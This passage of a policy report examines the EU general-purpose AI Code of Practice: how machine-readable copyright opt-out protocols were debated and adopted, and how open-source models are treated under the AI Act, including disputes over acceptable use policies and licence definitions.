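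All three drafts committed signatories only to "best efforts" on protocols other than robots.txt. The chairs argued that they could require full compliance only with an international standard, and that robots.txt was the only one available. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) answered that the Copyright Directive requires only that opt-outs be machine-readable. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the legal duty to respect opt-outs is absolute, so a provider could make its best efforts and still break the law.

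Relying on robots.txt also had practical drawbacks. It let a site owner block a particular crawler but not a particular use of the site's content. Authors whose work appears on someone else's site have no control over the file, and it does little to protect music and film, which mostly reach the public by other routes.

No assessment of the final chapter by Open Future has turned up. COMMUNIA published one on 21 July 2025, writing that the experts had "finally answered our calls" in Measure 1.3(1)(b). Rightsholders had made the same demand, so the change can't be credited to COMMUNIA alone. COMMUNIA also called the chapter's treatment of transparency a missed opportunity and wrote that the final text had left behind "all public disclosure commitments". This is wrong about Measure 1.3(4), which makes publication the required method of informing rightsholders, whereas the third draft gave it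 only as an example.

The stronger commitment also had little practical value at first, because nobody had yet agreed on any protocols. COMMUNIA had suggested in January 2025 that the AI Office keep an up-to-date list of standards, and in December the Commission began drawing up a similar list.

### The search for agreed protocols

The Commission asked for views on seven opt-out systems from a May 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office, and planned two workshops to agree on a list. It would review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Open Future commented on five of the seven in its response of 21 January 2026:

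| Protocol | Open Future's assessment | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | Refers explicitly to Article 4(3), but offers little choice of uses | Limited, mainly news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA assertions, stored in a file's metadata | Mature and well documented, but easily stripped from files and ill-suited to changing web pages | Limited |
| ai.txt | Apparently no longer maintained | Very limited |
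| Do Not Train registry | Apparently no longer maintained or accessible | Several million early entries |
| TDM·AI, based on codes calculated from the content | Conceptually strong and hard to strip, but immature and dependent on a registry | None yet |

By this account, none of the five was both mature and widely used, so none clearly met the second condition in Measure 1.3(1)(b). Open Future was not a neutral judge of TDM·AI, because TDM·AI closely resembles the registry it had recommended in 2024. Keller thought the other two systems, JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange, did not function as opt-outs. The study predated Cloudflare's signals and Really Simple Licensing. Keller recommended that the Commission look for a shared vocabulary instead of picking protocols, but by then the attempt to write one had been stalled for six months.

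The consultation and the first workshop, on 2 June 2026, both revealed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?*. After the workshop, CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, asked the Commission to also recognise IPTC metadata, which photographers and news agencies have attached to images for more than twenty years. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, warned against narrowing the Code's "already limited obligations" further.

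Technology companies had their own objections to the shortlist. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a project of the trade association CCIA, de Champris (2026) argued that none of the seven systems was fit for purpose. The Commission was paying particular attention to TDMRep and CAWG (a protocol for metadata in files), which de Champris thought would raise costs and fragment the web. De Champris also complained that the Commission had kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. The Commission's list of eligible participants includes rightsholders' associations but not technology ones, though the Commission did invite every model provider that had signed the Code.

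The Commission postponed the second workshop. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), from July, described the process as still under way. The Commission was also finishing a study on an opt-out registry that would identify works by digital fingerprints, much as Open Future had proposed. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs, and no list appears to have been published since. There is no public record of whether Keller attended the June workshop.

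At the end of October, four signatories, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced without waiting for the list that they would honour a shared training opt-out in robots.txt, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Site owners currently write rules for each company's crawler by name. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal by Anthropic employee Kelley, would let them write one rule for a purpose instead. Open Future recommended almost exactly this in 2024, when it called for "generic user agents" in robots.txt based on a common vocabulary, though nothing shows that Kelley took the idea from Open Future.

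Google told publishers that the signal was consistent with the Code, according to Media Innovation's report on Google's plans (2026). But the proposal is not an IETF standard, so Measure 1.3 does not yet appear to require anyone to follow it. The signal also still depends on whoever controls the website, and its scope differs between companies. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a preference about training generative models. According to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026), Google will also apply the signal to "grounding", in which its Gemini models draw on web pages to answer a question. A publisher could not use this signal alone to request that its articles be kept out of training but remain available for Gemini's answers.

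## Open models under the Code

The opt-out rules and the training-data summary apply to every provider of a GPAI model, including a university that gives its model away. The AI Act exempts providers of open models from some other duties. Open Future had argued since 2023 for lighter rules for open developers. Early drafts of the Code threatened those lighter rules because they called for restrictions that an open-source licence can't contain.

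### What the Act lifts and what it keeps

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from duties (a) and (b), which are to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for downstream firms. Article 54(6) also exempts those based outside the EU from appointing an EU representative. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its architecture and information on how to use it.

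These exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cites a count of 25 models above that threshold in February 2025.

Duties (c) and (d), the copyright policy and the training-data summary, still apply. In its July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, the European Commission (2025) explained that publishing weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the lifted duties are meant to ensure, but it "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training", and it does not show how the provider complied with copyright law. Developers who modify someone else's model so heavily that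 they become providers need a policy and a summary only for the data they added.

### What Open Future asked for in 2023

Open Future first asked for a broader open-source exemption than the Act eventually gave. In spring 2023 the European Parliament's draft exempted open-source AI unless it was commercially deployed or fell into certain risk categories, but one clause excluded all general-purpose models from the exemption. In a letter titled *AI Act open source exemption*, Open Future asked Parliament's negotiators to strike that clause. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons, Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe also signed. The letter gave the example of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that might have had to make nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database because it had released 154 versions of each of 16 models.

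Parliament kept the clause. In July, Open Future and five of the other signatories (GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and LAION) published a more modest proposal, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. In Open Future's announcement (2023), Keller wrote that the proposal "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open models.

The paper divided Parliament's proposed duties into two tiers. Transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every model put into service or placed on the market. The rest would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office.

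The second tier contained the duties that assume the provider is an established company. A quality management system needs staff who know the law, and volunteer projects rarely have such staff. Developers who train models on borrowed computers can't measure the energy use themselves. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have been responsible.

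The final Act was more lenient than the coalition's position on one point. It exempted open models from technical documentation, which the coalition had been willing to accept for everyone. It kept the summary of training data, which was also among the coalition's baseline duties. The coalition had an interest in the outcome, since GitHub and Hugging Face run platforms where developers share open models.

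### The dispute over acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy prohibits certain uses of a model. Open-source licences can't include such bans, because the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires that a licence not discriminate against any "field of endeavor". A developer can't release a model as open source and also forbid its use in, say, gambling or weapons research.

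According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft of the Code listed what an acceptable use policy had to contain, including prohibited uses, security protocols and rules for ending access after misuse. The second draft also required criteria for closing user accounts and an acknowledgement from users that they agreed to the policy. These terms suit an online service, but someone who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop has no account to close.

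The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* recounts how OSI opposed these provisions. In its feedback on the first draft, OSI argued that developers would have to choose between following the Code and being open source. It also argued that the bans would be unenforceable because downstream users could remove or ignore them. When OSI saw no improvement in the second draft, it wrote to the chairs together with "like-minded organizations".

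OSI's account is too broad in one respect, because the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already exempted open models without systemic risk from the entire documentation commitment, including the acceptable use policy. The conflict for those models came from Measure 2.10, which was new in the copyright section. It committed signatories to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their acceptable use policy, terms and conditions or equivalent documents, and made no exception for open models.

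COMMUNIA also opposed Measure 2.10, but for a different reason. It argued that Article 53(1)(c) concerns the copying of works for training, so the measure went beyond the Act by covering what people do with the finished model. COMMUNIA wanted the measure deleted for everyone, whereas an exemption would have addressed OSI's objection.

OSI does not name the organisations that signed its letter to the chairs, and there is no known public copy. Open Future may have signed it, but no source connects the foundation with the letter. Open Future is known to have signed the 2023 letter with open-source groups, but that letter went to different people and concerned a different text.

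The third draft gave the Open Source Initiative (OSI) what it wanted. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) exempted all models under a free and open-source licence from the commitment to prohibit infringing uses. The documentation template also began to accept "none exists" as an answer to the question about an acceptable use policy. Osborne attributes that change to "open source advocates" generally. The change also benefited closed models. An OSI employee in Brussels wrote on OSI's forum that an exemption for open source alone would have been enough, but that it made little sense to repeat existing law in everyone's licence.

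In the assessment that COMMUNIA and Open Future both published, Keller called the result "a big improvement for developers of open source AI models", because they no longer needed an acceptable use policy or had to "contractually limit any uses that are allowed by law". This comment, one item in a list of changes, is Open Future's only known comment on the dispute.

### A notice instead of a ban

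The final Code added a smaller duty for open models. Under Measure 1.4(1)(b), most signatories must prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms, but providers of open models need only "alert users to the prohibition" in the model's documentation, without affecting the open-source nature of the licence. Freshfields called this a new obligation, and it is new compared with the third draft. COMMUNIA wrote that the final text kept the earlier improvements for open-source AI, which is also fair, since a notice is much less demanding than the ban in the second draft.

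A notice and a ban differ in who can act against the user. A ban is a condition of the licence, so the provider can withdraw permission from a user who breaks it. A notice adds no condition and only reminds users of a law that already binds them, which rightsholders enforce rather than the provider.

This matters most when it is unclear whether a use is lawful. Suppose a cartoonist uses an open model to parody a film poster. If the licence bans infringing uses, the provider could decide that the picture infringes and try to end the cartoonist's right to use the model before a court has considered the parody exception. With a notice, the provider has no contractual claim, and the dispute is between the cartoonist and the film company.

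Open models are not exempt from the other half of the measure, the commitment to use technical safeguards against infringing output, but their providers may find it harder to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the output, but people who download the weights can leave the filter out. An open provider would probably have to act during training instead, for instance by removing duplicate texts so that the model is less likely to memorise them. The Code requires only "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards, which leaves room to take this into account. Open Future has no known reaction to either half of the final measure.

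### Which models count as open

The exemptions give companies a reason to call their models open, so the definition of an open model matters a great deal. On 22 April 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines (European Commission, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Open Future published a notice describing section 3.3.2 of the consultation document, which dealt with open-source models, but gave no opinion on it. Its choice of this section suggests that it may have sent a response, but none has been found.

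The final guidelines gave more examples of qualifying and disqualifying licences, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). To keep the exemptions, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must not make money from access to it.

| Term or practice | Compatible with the exemptions? |
|---|---|
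| Users must credit the developer or share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| The provider verifies users for security, without unfair discrimination | Yes |
| The licence restricts uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if proportionate and non-discriminatory |
| The provider sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
| The licence allows only research or non-commercial use | No |
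| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | No |
| The model is available only on the provider's own site, with fees or advertising | No |
| Users must give up personal data for purposes other than security | No |

The rule on user numbers affects Meta, whose Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. OSI had long accused Meta of "openwashing", or presenting restricted models as open.

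The rule on safety restrictions conflicts with OSI's principle that a licence must allow every field of use. It is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' earlier statement that a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and distribution on comparable terms. The 2023 coalition was less strict than OSI about use restrictions. Its paper presented BLOOM, a multilingual model, as a success of open development, although BLOOM's "Responsible AI License" forbids a list of harmful uses. Under the guidelines, such a licence could qualify if its restrictions are narrow enough.

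The guidelines do not require an open provider to publish its training data. OSI's definition of open-source AI is stricter, because a developer that withholds the data must describe it in detail. The OSI employee wrote that "a certain big tech company" had offered lawmakers an easier answer, in which publishing the weights was enough and all the problems with training data disappeared. The Act's definition is close to that answer on data, and only the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data compensates for this.

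### Lighter terms and full disclosure

Open Future wanted fewer duties for open developers, but it also wanted every provider to disclose its training data in detail. These aims conflict in practice, because a volunteer project may have nobody to compile all the information Open Future requested in its blueprint.

The 2023 paper comes closest to an answer. It based lighter treatment on what a duty demands of a developer. Open projects can't easily hire compliance staff, but they have to document their work anyway because new contributors and users depend on the documentation. The paper also treated "meaningful transparency about the training data", which it specified as the data's origin, composition and processing, as part of what makes AI open. On this view, open developers already owe their users this disclosure.

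The paper's best example is Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a dataset from LAION. Because the dataset was public, a reporter could search it and find pictures that contributed to these results. Closed models are known to have similar biases, but outsiders can't trace them this way.

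Small open projects earned high grades, which suggests that the burden is manageable. But these projects may not be typical, because those with good records are the most likely to publish early. The final template lets small firms list fewer domains, but eligibility depends on the provider's size, so a large company can't qualify by releasing an open model.

Disclosing data also creates legal risk. A photographer can search a public dataset for her pictures and sue its maker, but she can't search a secret one. If only open developers disclose their data, only they face this risk, so they have their own reason to want closed providers to have the same duty.

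Hugging Face, one of Open Future's partners in 2023, combined the same two aims in its comments on the third draft. Its *EU AI Act* welcomed the exemption of open models from the documentation format, which it considered partly redundant for them. But it regretted that providers of other models no longer had to tell downstream firms what their training data contained.

The exemption from technical documentation also makes the weaknesses of the public summary more serious for open models. Under Annex XI of the Act, that documentation includes information about training data. In the second draft of the Code, this included the share of data from each source and the measures taken on personal data and bias. Closed providers must have this information ready for the AI Office. For open models without systemic risk, the public summary is the only account of training data that the Act requires providers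 to prepare, although the AI Office can still request more. The coalition's 2023 proposal would have avoided this gap because it required technical documentation for every model.
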